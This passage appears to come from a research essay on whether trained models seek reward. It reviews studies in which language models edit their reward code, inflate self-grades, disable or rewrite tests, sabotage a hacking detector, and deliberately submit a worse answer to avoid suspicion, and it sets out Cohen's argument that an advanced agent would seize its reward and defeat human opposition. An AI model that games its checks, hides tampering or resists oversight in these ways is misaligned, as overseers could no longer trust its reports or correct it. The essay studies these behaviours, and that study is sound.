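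Running the contrastive test in ordinary conversation could help separate the accounts. A model with one grader-pleasing character should adapt to the grader's wishes wherever it believes a grader is present, including in a casual chat about holiday plans. A model whose grader-pleasing belongs to a separate persona should adapt to them mainly in settings that resemble its training tasks, even if it holds the same beliefs about the grader elsewhere.

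## Tampering with the reward signal

The o3 checkpoints that changed their code style to suit a grader did not tamper with the grader itself. A model that cared enough about its score might score higher by taking control of whatever produces the score. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent of a certain kind would have reason to do this, even if its designers only rewarded what they truly wanted.

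### Two explanations for the same rewards

In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with the example of a magic box. The box displays a number between 0 and 1 that always accurately measures how good the world is. A camera films the display, a program reads the number from the image, and an agent receives that number as its reward. The agent doesn't start with a model of the world, so it must learn from experience which actions raise the number.

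Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. Its reward could be the number on the box or whatever number the camera records. Both predict the same rewards as long as the camera points at the box, so no amount of this experience changes the odds between them.

The agent can test which hypothesis is true by holding a sheet of paper marked "1" in front of the camera. The reward will still match the number on the box if the box hypothesis is true, but it will be 1 if the camera hypothesis is true. In this set-up the camera hypothesis is true, so the agent will learn that it can earn the maximum reward without improving the world.

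The experiment can be worth trying even if the agent thinks the camera hypothesis is unlikely. Suppose that the agent currently earns 0.6 per step, and that the experiment costs it one step's reward if the box hypothesis is true. If the camera hypothesis is true, the agent can leave the paper in place and earn 1 on this step and every later one. Write p for the probability it gives the camera hypothesis and γ for its discount on later rewards. The experiment is worthwhile if

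p · (1 − 0.6)/(1 − γ) > (1 − p) · 0.6.

With γ = 0.999, the left-hand side is 400p, so the agent should try the experiment if p is above about 0.15%. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, so p has to be above 60%.

### The six assumptions

Cohen defends the argument's six assumptions in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. The figure in the title is an estimate of the risk that advanced AI causes an existential catastrophe.

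1. **The agent can come up with the camera hypothesis.** The paper assumes that an advanced agent generates hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does.
2. **It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally.** Otherwise it might never run a worthwhile experiment. Cohen names some possible exceptions, including a pessimistic agent that Cohen designed in theory.
3. **It has no large bias against the camera hypothesis.** An agent that has only ever seen chess boards might have one, because "reward comes from winning" is much simpler than a theory involving the Earth, a computer and a memory cell that records who won. An agent that already models the real world has less reason to dismiss the second theory.
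4. **A cheap experiment exists.** This is doubtful for an agent with a short horizon, which gives up a larger share of all the reward it cares about.
5. **Lasting control of the reward is possible.** The paper assumes that an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out. Cohen has proposed an exception here too, a design that seals the agent and its human operator in together until the episode ends.
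6. **The agent would win a conflict over that control.** People would try to move the paper away from the camera, and the paper assumes that a sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker opponent at any game it is possible to win.

If all six assumptions hold, the agent gains by stopping anyone from interfering with its reward, and it can always use more resources to make that reward more secure. Cohen concludes that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would kill everyone.

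In Everitt and colleagues' terms, the agent with the sheet of paper tampers with the input to its reward function, not the function itself. Cohen considers tampering with the function a phantom problem for agents that plan using a model of the world. If the agent already knows its reward function, it doesn't need to model that function as part of the world, and it won't try to change something its model doesn't include.

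### How well the argument fits a language model

Current language models plausibly meet the first and third assumptions. Their training data includes text about graders and reward, and some reason about their graders unprompted. A coding model has no obvious reason to dismiss the idea that its reward is whatever the scoring script outputs.

The second and fourth are less certain, because they concern an agent that observes its reward, keeps learning from it and plans far ahead to get more. In ordinary training, a language model never sees its reward, and each episode ends with the task, so the model has little time to benefit from an experiment. After release, its weights usually stay fixed. Cohen accepts that an agent that has stopped learning can't run the experiment, but expects developers to want agents that continue to learn.

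A language model also begins as an imitator of human text. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) rejects six arguments that a sufficiently advanced system trained to imitate people would risk human extinction. Reinforcement learning moves the model away from imitation, although developers often penalise the model for moving too far. Cohen thinks this penalty could make the second assumption fail, but expects the penalty to become much less useful once reinforcement learning produces superhuman abilities.

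The fifth and sixth depend on a model's access and ability. A coding agent that can edit its own tests already has some control over its reward, but it is still far from being able to defeat people who want to take that control back.

All six assumptions matter only if the agent tries to get reward, which Turner doubts. In reply, Cohen imagines an agent that designers repeatedly place in unfamiliar video games, with fifty attempts at each. To do well, it has to work out what produces reward in each game and then do more of it. Cohen argues that an agent with this skill would also consider using it elsewhere, but grants that a program could become superhuman at chess by trying only to win.

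The video-game example makes a good case that agents that see their reward, such as the networks trained to switch levers, come to pursue it. The case is weaker for a coding model, which has to judge its progress from test output and user comments and may come to pursue those instead.

### *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024) was the first experiment to test reward tampering in a language model. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model on a curriculum of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious misbehaviour. At first, the model could earn reward by agreeing with a user's political views or flattering a user's work. Later, it could earn reward by altering a checklist so that unfinished work appeared complete. The researchers kept the final task out of training. In that task, the model had access to code that computed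 its reward.

After the full curriculum, the model edited its reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730. In seven of those 45, it also took steps to avoid detection. A model that had not gone through the curriculum never tampered in 100,000 trials. Turner gives a lower count for the trained model, 8 in about 33,000, but the rate is well under 1% on either count.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) review this experiment in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* and note that neither retraining on milder tasks nor training for harmlessness eliminated the tampering. They still rate the overall evidence for reward hacking as only "weakly plausible", partly because ordinary training may never produce a curriculum like the experiment's. This rating concerns the quality of the evidence rather than the probability of the behaviour.

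The experiment shows that tampering can arise from training that never rewarded it directly. But a model whose main aim was reward would presumably have made the edit far more often than once in 730 trials, and Turner cites the low rate as support for the 2022 argument. The low rate is weaker evidence if the model often failed to notice the opportunity or didn't realise that the code set its reward, because it would then have left the code alone whatever its main aim.

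### Models that grade themselves

Giving the model direct control of its reward removes most of this uncertainty. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, first work out when manipulation is the best policy. Suppose that rewards range from 0 to 1, that honest work earns at most r_task per step, which is less than 1, and that the agent can always take a manipulating action that earns 1. If it manipulates at every step, it earns 1/(1 − γ) in total, the most that any policy could earn. If it works honestly for one step and then does as well as possible, it earns at most r_task + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least

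1/(1 − γ) − [r_task + γ/(1 − γ)] = 1 − r_task,

which is always positive. The best policy therefore manipulates at every step, however much or little it cares about the future.

This proof doesn't show that training will find the best policy, so Africa and Ting trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles. In one condition, the reward was an external score. In another, the models also graded their own work, but the reward was still the external score. In a third, the self-grade was the reward.

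When Llama's grades of its own summaries were used as the reward, its reward rose to about 0.95 while the external score stayed near 0.05. With external rewards, the external score was about 0.20. Self-grades for summaries exceeded external scores by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they did not, so much of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence. On film reviews, where answers are clearly right or wrong, the gap was only about 0.20 even when the self-grade was the reward. Mistral also inflated the grades it gave its arithmetic answers but still got 75% of them right.

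Neither model had to represent its reward to learn to give itself high scores. In the three-action example, the factor π(a) kept the policy from learning to press a button it almost never pressed. These models already tended to grade themselves generously, so they often took the high-reward action, and training could strengthen it from the start, like any other habit.

### Tampering in coding environments

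Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) used conditions closer to real training. The researchers told a model about ways to cheat, either in invented documents or in the prompt, and trained it in some of Anthropic's coding environments where those cheats worked. Some of the cheats interfered with the testing process or its reported results, which is tampering with the reward signal when the tests set the reward.

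The model learned to cheat and then misbehaved in unrelated situations. For example, when the researchers asked it to help with code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Training may have made the model more uncooperative in general, or given it aims beyond the task. A desire for reward on the current task explains the sabotage less easily, because weakening a detector for later use wouldn't raise that reward.

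Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, reports that all four models learned to cheat in most runs when the prompt described the cheats, even though it also told the models not to use them. Wider misalignment was inconsistent. In a test of whether models disrupt a monitor, misalignment rates ranged from 1% to 18% among the most misaligned runs in this setting.

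Golechha and colleagues also found that a penalty for moving too far from the original model could lead a model to cheat while its written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. A model's reasoning may therefore not show that it is tampering.

In both of these studies, the researchers supplied the cheats. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov instead let gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 discover them through reinforcement learning on varied coding tasks with exploitable tests. Both models learned to cheat, and gpt-oss-120b often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so. On one set of tasks, gpt-oss-120b mostly changed the tests or looked up the expected answers, while Kimi mostly hard-coded answers. Both also found ways to disable the test machinery so that any solution would pass.

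Partway through training, the researchers added a stern instruction never to manipulate the evaluation. Cheating fell briefly and then rose again, and the models' reasoning contained no mention of the instruction.

A model with a general drive for reward should look for ways to raise its score in unfamiliar tasks, but these models seldom did. In a maze task, the model could search for a file containing the reward function. It usually didn't search hard enough to find the file, but the few times it found it, it exploited the function successfully. In a number-guessing task, both models took the highest-reward action if they came across it, but rarely explored enough to do so.

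Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models learned a set of tricks and a mild tendency to use them. They found essentially no wider misalignment. They caution that a small length penalty may have discouraged exploration, that nearly all the training tasks involved software, and that longer or better-tuned training might have produced a stronger drive.

Højmark and colleagues found that a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat was more responsive to what it believed graders wanted. This is consistent with the lack of a general drive to tamper with the reward signal, because a model can respond more to a grader's preferences without looking for ways to control the grader.

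*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) found a much higher rate of tampering. The researchers gave small language models machine-learning tasks in a folder that also contained the scoring code, and the models changed that code in half of all episodes without being told to. But the researchers counted any edit to the scoring file as attempted tampering, whatever its purpose. The rate was also exactly 50% for both language models, each of which ran in two agent set-ups. The same figure would result if one set-up always edited the file and the other never did, so the result may reflect how the agents worked more than their goals.

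### Why hard-coding an answer is weak evidence

Specification gaming is far more common than tampering, and models do it even without training on the task. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four language models simple text-based grid games, each with a visible reward and a hidden score for what its designers wanted. In a boat race, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over one rewarding tile instead of completing laps.

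One of the games has a shortcut that the agent should not take and a supervisor who is present only some of the time. All four models preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. GPT-5-mini earned an average visible reward of 28.1 and a hidden score of 13.4. A model acting on beliefs about oversight should have behaved differently when the supervisor was away, so these models seem to have gamed the task without taking the supervisor into account.

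The closest case to tampering was a gardening game in which the agent can make dry tomatoes look watered. GPT-5-mini got a visible reward of 13.3 there but a hidden score of only 3.4. The prompts didn't explain the goal or the reward in any of the games, so confusion may have caused some of this behaviour. When the researchers told one Qwen model to complete laps in the boat race, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. Confusion is unlikely to explain everything, because the gap between the two scores grew when the researchers trained smaller models directly on the visible reward.

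A coding model that hard-codes the answer to a test does not alter the test or the score. It may want reward, but it may also think that the user asked for the test to pass, or be repeating a trick that worked in training. Behaviour helps distinguish these explanations only if it is much more likely under one than under the others. If, for example, 90% of models that want reward would hard-code the answer to an impossible test, and so would 80% of models that had merely learned the trick, then seeing a model do it multiplies the odds that it wants reward, rather than having merely learned the trick, by 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, which hardly changes them.

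Tampering is somewhat better evidence, because it shows that the model will interfere with the scoring process itself. But training can make tampering a habit too, as with the model that learned to skip difficult tests. It would be more informative to give a model a direct choice between the reward and the task, which testing Turner's predictions would require.

### Turner's two predictions

Turner predicts that no published result will show a model trained by reinforcement learning that meets three conditions:

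- When it has a clear choice between more reward without completing the task and completing the task without more reward, it chooses the reward more than 70% of the time, across a variety of tasks.
- This behaviour comes from standard reinforcement learning, and not from instructions to maximise reward or training on examples of doing so.
- The model tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by changing the reward function, altering stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

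The second prediction concerns a stricter result, which must also show that the model was not just imitating stories about AI systems that crave reward. Researchers could show this by replicating the behaviour in a model that had never read about AI, by showing that the behaviour persists when such stereotypes are removed, or by tracing it convincingly to reinforcement learning alone.

| Evidence | Chooses reward over the task more than 70% of the time | Comes from standard training | Tries to influence the signal |
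|---|---|---|---|
| *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* | No direct choice, and it edited the reward function in about 0.1% of trials | Partly, since the curriculum rewarded milder misbehaviour | Yes |
| Africa and Ting | No direct choice | Doubtful, since the model set its own reward | Yes, through inflated grades |
| Anthropic's production environments | No direct choice | Partly, since researchers first described the cheats | Yes, with some of the cheats |
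| Yudelson and Ivanov | No direct choice, and cheating was patchy in new tasks | Mostly, though researchers chose exploitable tasks | Yes, with some of the cheats |
| o3 checkpoints | No direct choice, but 39–42% of final actions were aimed at the grader in tests designed to reveal this | Yes | Not shown |

None of these results meets all three conditions. The third is the easiest to satisfy, and it doesn't require editing any code. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Deceiving the scoring process counts under Turner's criteria, but this is a single episode.

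The first condition has the least support, partly because none of these experiments tested it directly. The late o3 checkpoint that broke its promise to a supervisor doesn't qualify, because it believed that the grader rewarded completing the task. A direct test would make the coding model choose between a fixed bug and a recorded 1 across many kinds of task. Yudelson and Ivanov's models would be good candidates, because they learned to tamper through reinforcement learning alone.

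## The paradox of hedonism applied to trained models

Philosophers have long claimed that people who aim directly at their own pleasure tend to get less of it than people who care about other things. If the same were true of reward, a model that aimed at its reward would get less of it than one that aimed to do the task well, and training would weaken the first aim without developers having to intervene. Whether the same is true of reward depends on why people who aim at pleasure tend to get less of it.

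### The paradox in Butler, Mill and Sidgwick

The classic statement of the paradox is the eleventh sermon in Joseph Butler's *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* (1726). Butler distinguishes self-love, a general desire for one's own happiness, from particular desires for things like food, honour or another person's good. Eating gives pleasure, unlike swallowing a stone, because people have an appetite for food. He argues that happiness consists in satisfying particular desires, so a person with only self-love would have nothing to enjoy. Self-love is still useful in moderation because it motivates people to get what they enjoy. Butler wanted to show that loving one's neighbour is no more opposed to self-interest than ambition is.

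John Stuart Mill's *Autobiography* (1873) describes how a breakdown led him to a similar view. In the autumn of 1826, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he was working for happened at once, and realised that he would not. He was depressed for months, until a passage in a French memoir moved him to tears. "Ask yourself whether you are happy, and you cease to be so," he wrote. He still believed that happiness was the purpose of life, but now thought that people reach it only by aiming at something else.

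Mill's story fits this theory less neatly than it seems to. Before the crisis he was already aiming to reform the world rather than to please himself, although he counted on this aim to make him happy. He blamed his education, which had used praise and blame, reward and punishment, to teach him to associate pleasure with the general good. He thought associations made this way were artificial, and that his habit of analysing everything had worn them away.

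Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), calls the problem "the fundamental paradox of Hedonism" but thinks Butler overstated it, because people often enjoy sights and smells they had no earlier desire for. Sidgwick finds the paradox mainly in active pleasures. Someone may start a game for fun, with no wish to win. The game becomes fun only once they want to win, and a player who keeps checking for enjoyment never becomes fully absorbed.

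### Why aiming at pleasure might fail

These writers rely on different explanations, which Alexander Dietz's *Explaining the Paradox of Hedonism* (2018) helps separate. One explanation is that some pleasures depend on wanting something other than pleasure. Friendship is among the greatest sources of pleasure, but a person who does everything for pleasure never acts for a friend's sake, and so arguably can't have friends.

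Dietz develops a more general version of the paradox from Butler. It assumes that people feel pleasure only if, and because, they want something for its own sake and believe that they have it. Someone who wants to run can start running, notice this and be pleased. But someone who wants only pleasure would have to believe that they have felt, are feeling or will feel pleasure to feel any. If they have never felt any, that belief could come true only because they believed it.

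Dietz then assumes that a rational person believes something only on evidence that it is true whether or not they believe it. The hedonist can't have such evidence, like a patient who knows that her pill is a placebo. The patient would recover if she believed she would, but she has no grounds for believing it. A perfectly rational and well-informed person who had always wanted only pleasure would therefore never feel any. Dietz doesn't claim to have proved this, since there are serious alternatives to both assumptions. Dietz expects real people to face a milder version of the problem.

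Sidgwick's game illustrates a different explanation: thinking about pleasure spoils the activity that would have produced it. This problem is easier to escape. Sidgwick thinks a person can step back now and then to consider what is enjoyable, and then become absorbed again. He concludes that the pursuit of pleasure is "practically self-limiting" rather than futile.

People may also be wrong about what pleases them. Dietz cites claims that people overestimate how much extra income will add to their happiness and underestimate how much a long commute will reduce it. They also tend to imagine how an event will feel at the time and expect that feeling to last longer than it does. Someone who pursues pleasure with mistaken beliefs like these will often choose badly.

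If the paradox arises from mistaken beliefs about pleasure, better predictions would remove it. On Dietz's own account, however, the problem gets worse as the hedonist becomes more rational and better informed. This difference is important for trained models because, if aiming at reward fails only through mistakes, the protection this gives will shrink as models become more capable.

### Experiments on valuing happiness

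Mauss, Tamir and colleagues (2011), in *Can Seeking Happiness Make People Happy?*, tested whether valuing happiness makes people less happy. They recruited 70 women and later excluded one who suspected the set-up. Some read an invented newspaper article claiming that people who make themselves happier become healthier, more successful and more popular. The others read the same text with "making accurate judgments" in place of happiness. Each woman then watched a two-minute film clip, either a happy one of a figure skater winning or a sad one.

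The women who had read about happiness reacted less positively to the happy clip than those in the control group. The article had no such effect on reactions to the sad clip. Disappointment with their own feelings statistically accounted for the less positive reactions to the happy clip, which fits the researchers' explanation that people who value happiness set themselves a high standard and feel bad when they miss it.

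The experiment was small, with about 17 women in each of its four groups. The article also changed people's values only modestly. In a pilot study, it raised agreement with statements such as "Feeling happy is extremely important to me" from 4.0 to 4.6 on a seven-point scale.

Mauss and colleagues also surveyed 59 women. Those who valued happiness more had lower well-being and more symptoms of depression, but only if they had been under little stress. A survey can't rule out that unhappiness leads people to value happiness more. In an earlier experiment, reported in *The pursuit and assessment of happiness may be self-defeating*, Schooler, Ariely and Loewenstein played people music that was neither clearly pleasant nor unpleasant. Those told to make themselves as happy as possible reported a worse mood than those given no instruction, though such an explicit instruction may have let them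 guess the experiment's purpose.

Later results are mixed. *Psychological inflexibility and valuing happiness*, a study of Spanish women, found that valuing happiness was associated with more negative feelings but found no significant overall effect on two other measures of well-being. PsyPost's *New psychology research untangles the links between valuing happiness and well-being* notes that the correlation differs between cultures. *Valuing Happiness is Not a Good Way of Pursuing Happiness* describes a further experiment in which leading people to value happiness made them report more loneliness. This supports the general idea, but the experiment measured loneliness rather than the reaction to a happy film.

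Even if the film result is sound, its explanation applies only to goals that consist of feelings. Disappointment is a form of unhappiness, so it directly reduces the happiness the person was seeking. Mauss and colleagues contrast happiness with school grades, since a student can be disappointed with their work and still get high marks.

### Railton's sophisticated hedonist

Peter Railton's *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984) describes a "sophisticated hedonist", someone who wants the happiest possible life and has learned about the paradox. This person doesn't think about happiness when doing so would make them less happy.

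Railton describes a tennis player whose obsession with winning is making them play worse. A professional advises the player to care more about tennis itself. The player does, and then enjoys the sport more and wins more often. They still want to win and don't hide this from themselves. They would have dropped the new approach if it had hurt their play.

The sophisticated hedonist treats friendship the same way. They can help a friend for the friend's sake, without thinking about their own happiness, but they would live differently if their way of life kept them from the happiest life open to them. Railton stresses that such a person wouldn't abandon a friend after one unhappy afternoon, because commitments that are constantly reviewed bring little happiness. He also allows that the happiest people may be those who would knowingly give up some happiness for other values, and so are not hedonists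 of any kind.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) calls a theory about what to aim at indirectly self-defeating for a person if trying to achieve its aims makes that person achieve them less well. Parfit sets aside cases where people try and fail, because the fault then lies with them, and focuses on cases where the harm comes from having the disposition to pursue the aims at all. In one example, Kate is a writer who cares so much about her books that she sometimes works herself into exhaustion and depression. She would be happier if she worked less hard, but she could reliably stop in time only if she cared much less about the books, and then her work would bore her.

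A theory is self-effacing if, by its own standards, everyone should believe some other theory instead. Parfit argues that self-effacement is no objection to a theory, because people who switch to the other theory still achieve the original theory's aims. *On Indirectly Self-defeating Moral Theories* replies that the obstacles to acting on a theory can also prevent people from acquiring the dispositions it recommends. Mill, for example, was convinced that caring about others would make him happy, but this conviction did not make him care about them.

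### The argument about training

A model doesn't face Mill's difficulty, because the training algorithm changes its dispositions from outside. Butler, Mill and the others were writing about people, but one can reconstruct a parallel argument for a trained policy:

1. Training strengthens whatever earns more reward, whether or not the policy aims at reward.
2. In some tasks, a policy that aims at reward earns less than one that aims at something else.
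3. In those tasks, training therefore favours policies that aim at something else.
4. A policy that does not represent reward has no motive to tamper with it.
5. In those tasks, training therefore favours policies with no motive to tamper.

The policy-gradient formula supports premise 1 because it includes an action's probability and reward but not the motive behind the action. Step 3 follows if the model tries both approaches often enough for training to compare them. In Meinke's toy model, premise 2 amounts to a negative skill gap.

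Step 5 does not follow from the others as they stand, because step 3 is about policies that don't aim at reward and premise 4 is about policies that don't represent it. An agent can represent a goal without aiming at it, as Railton's tennis player does with winning.

### Whether aiming at reward earns less

Butler's explanation gives premise 2 almost no support. A test suite returns 1 if the patch works, whatever goal the coding model was pursuing when it wrote the patch. Dietz says that most desires are not self-defeating, and that we normally expect people who care only about doing well at school, sport or work to do better than others. In this respect, reward is much more like a school grade than like pleasure.

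The explanation from friendship fails for a similar reason. Railton notes that a hedonist has to become a loyal friend, because merely seeming loyal doesn't bring the same happiness. But a grader has access only to the model's output, so seeming to care about the user can earn as much reward as caring.

The circle Dietz describes could arise only if a model's reward depended on its own belief that it was doing well. Africa and Ting's self-grading models come closest to this, but the models avoided the circle by inflating their grades. Dietz grants that an irrational hedonist could similarly become happy by believing, without evidence, that they are happy.

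Mistaken beliefs are a more plausible reason for a model to lose reward. Suppose hidden tests cover three unusual inputs, and the coding model handles only the inputs it expects the tests to include. If it has an independent 80% chance of anticipating each one, it passes all three tests about 51% of the time (0.8³). A model that tries to write complete code might pass 90% of the time. Guessing does better only if the model anticipates each input more than about 96.5% of the time, since 0.965³ is about 0.9.

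But a reward-seeker that knew how unreliable its guesses were would also write complete code, because that would earn the most reward. So the model loses reward because it is overconfident. This is Parfit's uninteresting case, in which the fault lies with the agent and not with its aim.

Attention could matter too. If an episode allows 10,000 tokens and the model uses 1,000 of them reasoning about its grader, it has 9,000 left for fixing the bug. On hard tasks it may run out before it finds a fix. However, Claude's unstated grader awareness suggests that a network may be able to track a grader with less attention than a person needs to track their own enjoyment.

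A developer can also penalise a model for aiming at reward when this can be detected. Parfit's example of a stranded driver shows how this might work. The driver's car breaks down in the desert at night, and he offers a stranger a large sum to drive him home, payable on arrival. He never does what he believes will be worse for him, so once home he would not pay. He also can't lie convincingly, so the stranger leaves him there. A trustworthy driver would have got home. Similarly, if a grader could reliably detect that a model was working for the grade and marked it down for this, a model that cared about the task would score higher.

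The example depends on the driver being unable to deceive. Parfit points out that a driver who could deceive might do best to appear trustworthy while remaining ready to break promises. A grader that reads only the model's answer, or only its written reasoning, rewards the same pretence.

There is also evidence against premise 2 in some tasks, since steering Claude away from grader awareness lowered its reward where the grader could be exploited. But a model can use information about grading without aiming at reward, and premise 2 is only about some tasks. What training favours overall depends heavily on how many such tasks there are.

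### A mixture of sound and faulty graders

Suppose a model trains on many coding tasks, a few of which have faulty graders. On tasks with sound graders, a model that aims at the task succeeds 90% of the time. A model that aims at the grade succeeds 87% of the time, because it gets distracted and is penalized for visible grade-chasing. On tasks with faulty graders, the model that aims at the task earns the reward only 10% of the time, while the model that aims at the grade earns it 70% of the time.

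If f is the share of faulty graders, aiming at the task earns more as long as

0.03 · (1 − f) > 0.60 · f,

which holds when f is below about 4.8%, or one task in 21. Above that level, premise 2 remains true of most individual tasks, but training as a whole favours aiming at the grade.

A third policy does better than both. Like Railton's tennis player, it focuses on the task itself where that works best, but it changes its approach when it detects a faulty grader.

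| Share of faulty graders | Always aims at the task | Always aims at the grade | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | 0.870 | 0.900 |
| 2% | 0.884 | 0.867 | 0.896 |
| 10% | 0.820 | 0.853 | 0.880 |

These are average rewards, and they assume that checking for faulty graders doesn't lower reward. If checking lowers the average reward by 0.01, the switching policy beats the one that always aims at the task only when more than about 1.7% of graders are faulty. Below that rate, the policy that never checks gets more reward. This is the closest counterpart to Railton's suggestion that the happiest people may not be hedonists of any kind.

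Whether training could find the switching policy depends on whether a network can separate the two approaches. Kate can't separate them, because the devotion that makes her work rewarding also drives her to exhaustion. If a model's care for its task were similarly indivisible, it would keep doing honest work under a faulty grader and get a lower score. But the account of split personas suggests that language models can keep such habits separate. The numbers here are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for a language model.

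Even when aiming at reward lowers the reward a model earns, training may never eliminate the habit. The factor p(1 − p) in Meinke's first equation slows both the growth and the decline of a rare habit. With a constant gap of −0.05 and a learnability of 1, the share of reward-seeking attempts takes about 2,200 units of time to fall from 50% to 1%, and about 18,000 more to fall from 1% to 0.1%. A model could leave training with a small tendency to seek reward, and later training that rewarded this tendency could revive it.

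### Tampering without a motive

Premise 4 is true almost by definition if the motive is a desire for reward, but a policy can tamper without one, like the model that learned to skip difficult tests. Other goals can also lead to tampering. A model might want the test report to show no failures because it has learned that clean reports please users, and it could forge the report without knowing that the number at the bottom sets its reward. Premise 4 therefore rules out plans directed at reward, but not accidents, habits or tampering for other reasons. Plans directed at reward may be the most dangerous kind of tampering because they can carry over to unfamiliar reward mechanisms.

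The move from not aiming at reward to not representing it is a larger problem. A language model already has the concept of reward from pretraining. The paradox doesn't imply that people who aim at other things are ignorant of pleasure, and Sidgwick recommends that they consider it from time to time. To reach step 5, the argument would need another premise, that simply having information about reward lowers the reward a model gets. The steering result is evidence against that premise in the environments Anthropic tested.

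### What a Railton-style policy would look like

A coding model that resembled Railton's hedonist would reason about the bug it was fixing and rarely or never mention graders. It would handle empty files because users need that. But it would change its approach if it learned that careful work no longer earned reward.

This condition differs from one that every trained policy meets. If careful work had earned low reward during training, the algorithm would have produced a different policy, so the model would not act as it does if doing so had been incompatible with high reward. But the training algorithm makes that adjustment, and the model need not have any tendency to adjust. Railton's hedonist has that tendency himself. To look for it in a model, researchers have to keep the model's weights fixed.

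The concern would then be the condition on which the model keeps its everyday motives, rather than the motives themselves. Railton argues that a person can be committed to doing the most good overall and still be a real friend, as long as this commitment only regulates the friendship without being the motive within it. Cocking and Oakley (1995) make a similar objection to this view, arguing that the regulating commitment is itself the problem. By the same argument, a developer who found no trace of reward in a model's reasoning would have learned little about what the model would do once honest work stopped earning reward.

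A policy of this kind might not stay that way. Sidgwick observes that people very often forget their original goal and come to value the means for its own sake. A model that at first fixed bugs for reward might end up wanting bugs fixed, especially if it never acted on its tendency to switch during training. Mill's experience suggests that the opposite could also happen. A model that reflected on why it cared about fixing bugs might find no reason except that training had rewarded it for doing so, and it might then care less. Both arguments are analogies with people, and we can't tell from them how often a network would change in these ways.

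### A test for hidden conditions

Researchers could look for a Railton-style policy by giving a model with fixed weights a long series of small coding tasks and showing it a score after each. At first, careful fixes would score well. Then the scoring would change so that careful fixes scored badly and patches that only printed the expected output scored well. The user's request would stay the same throughout.

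| Policy | Reasoning before the change | Behaviour after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Aims directly at reward | Often about the scoring | Switches to shallow patches quickly |
| Railton-style | About the bug | Keeps fixing bugs for a while, then switches |
| Cares about the task for its own sake | About the bug | Keeps fixing bugs and may report that the scoring looks wrong |

A short test could fail to distinguish the last two, because a sophisticated hedonist doesn't give up a commitment over one bad result. The series has to be long enough for persistent low scores to be good evidence that careful work no longer leads to reward.

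A helpful model might also switch because it took the low scores as a sign that the user wanted something different. To address this, researchers could use the contrastive method that Højmark and colleagues used to test beliefs about graders, first teaching the model that users want careful fixes even when the grader doesn't reward them. They could also run a control in which the same numbers appear under an unrelated label, such as server temperature. A model that switched in both conditions would be reacting to any falling number, not to reward in particular.

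If the model switched only when the numbers were scores, researchers could look inside it for a signal that tracked them. Removing that signal should stop a Railton-style policy from switching without changing the quality of its ordinary work. If its ordinary work got worse, the signal probably had a more general function, as the value neurons in Xu and colleagues' experiments seemed to. A model that recognised the test might keep fixing bugs because it predicted that researchers would approve, so continued careful work would be weaker evidence than a switch.

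## Whether keeping reward out of view reduces reward-seeking and tampering

The paradox of hedonism gives little reason to expect that training alone will produce models that ignore their reward. Developers could try to produce such models by changing how feedback reaches the model, removing signs of grading from its prompts, or changing what it reads about reward before reinforcement learning begins. They could also do the opposite and tell the model that it may exploit the grader.

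### Treating reward as evidence

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, consider a chess agent that gets 1 for winning and −1 for losing. A sufficiently intelligent agent would alter its sensor to always report 1. They propose that the agent instead treat reward as evidence about an unknown utility function, which assigns values to states of the world and not to sensor readings.

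This change isn't enough, because the agent can forge the evidence. Suppose it can either reach a neutral position or lose. It assigns probability 2/3 to a utility function u₁, under which a loss is worth −1, and 1/3 to u₂, under which a loss is worth 1. The neutral position is worth 0 under both. If the agent loses on purpose and sets its sensor to report 1, only u₂ is consistent with that reading. The agent would then be certain of u₂ and value its loss at 1, so it prefers this plan to the neutral position.

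Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to restrict the agent's actions. Write B(r | s) for the probability that the sensor reports r in state s, and C(r | s) for the probability that r is the true value of s, given what the agent currently believes about the utility functions. The agent may take an action only if B and C agree for every reward in every state the action could lead to. If it loses and forges the reading, B(1 | s) is 1 but C(1 | s) is only 1/3, so the rule forbids the plan. The value of any permitted action a then reduces to

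V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s),

where the sum runs over states s and utility functions u. The observed reward no longer appears. Losing is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position. It can still learn from the rewards it receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge: deciding to look shouldn't change anyone's estimate of whether there is milk, but seeing the milk should.

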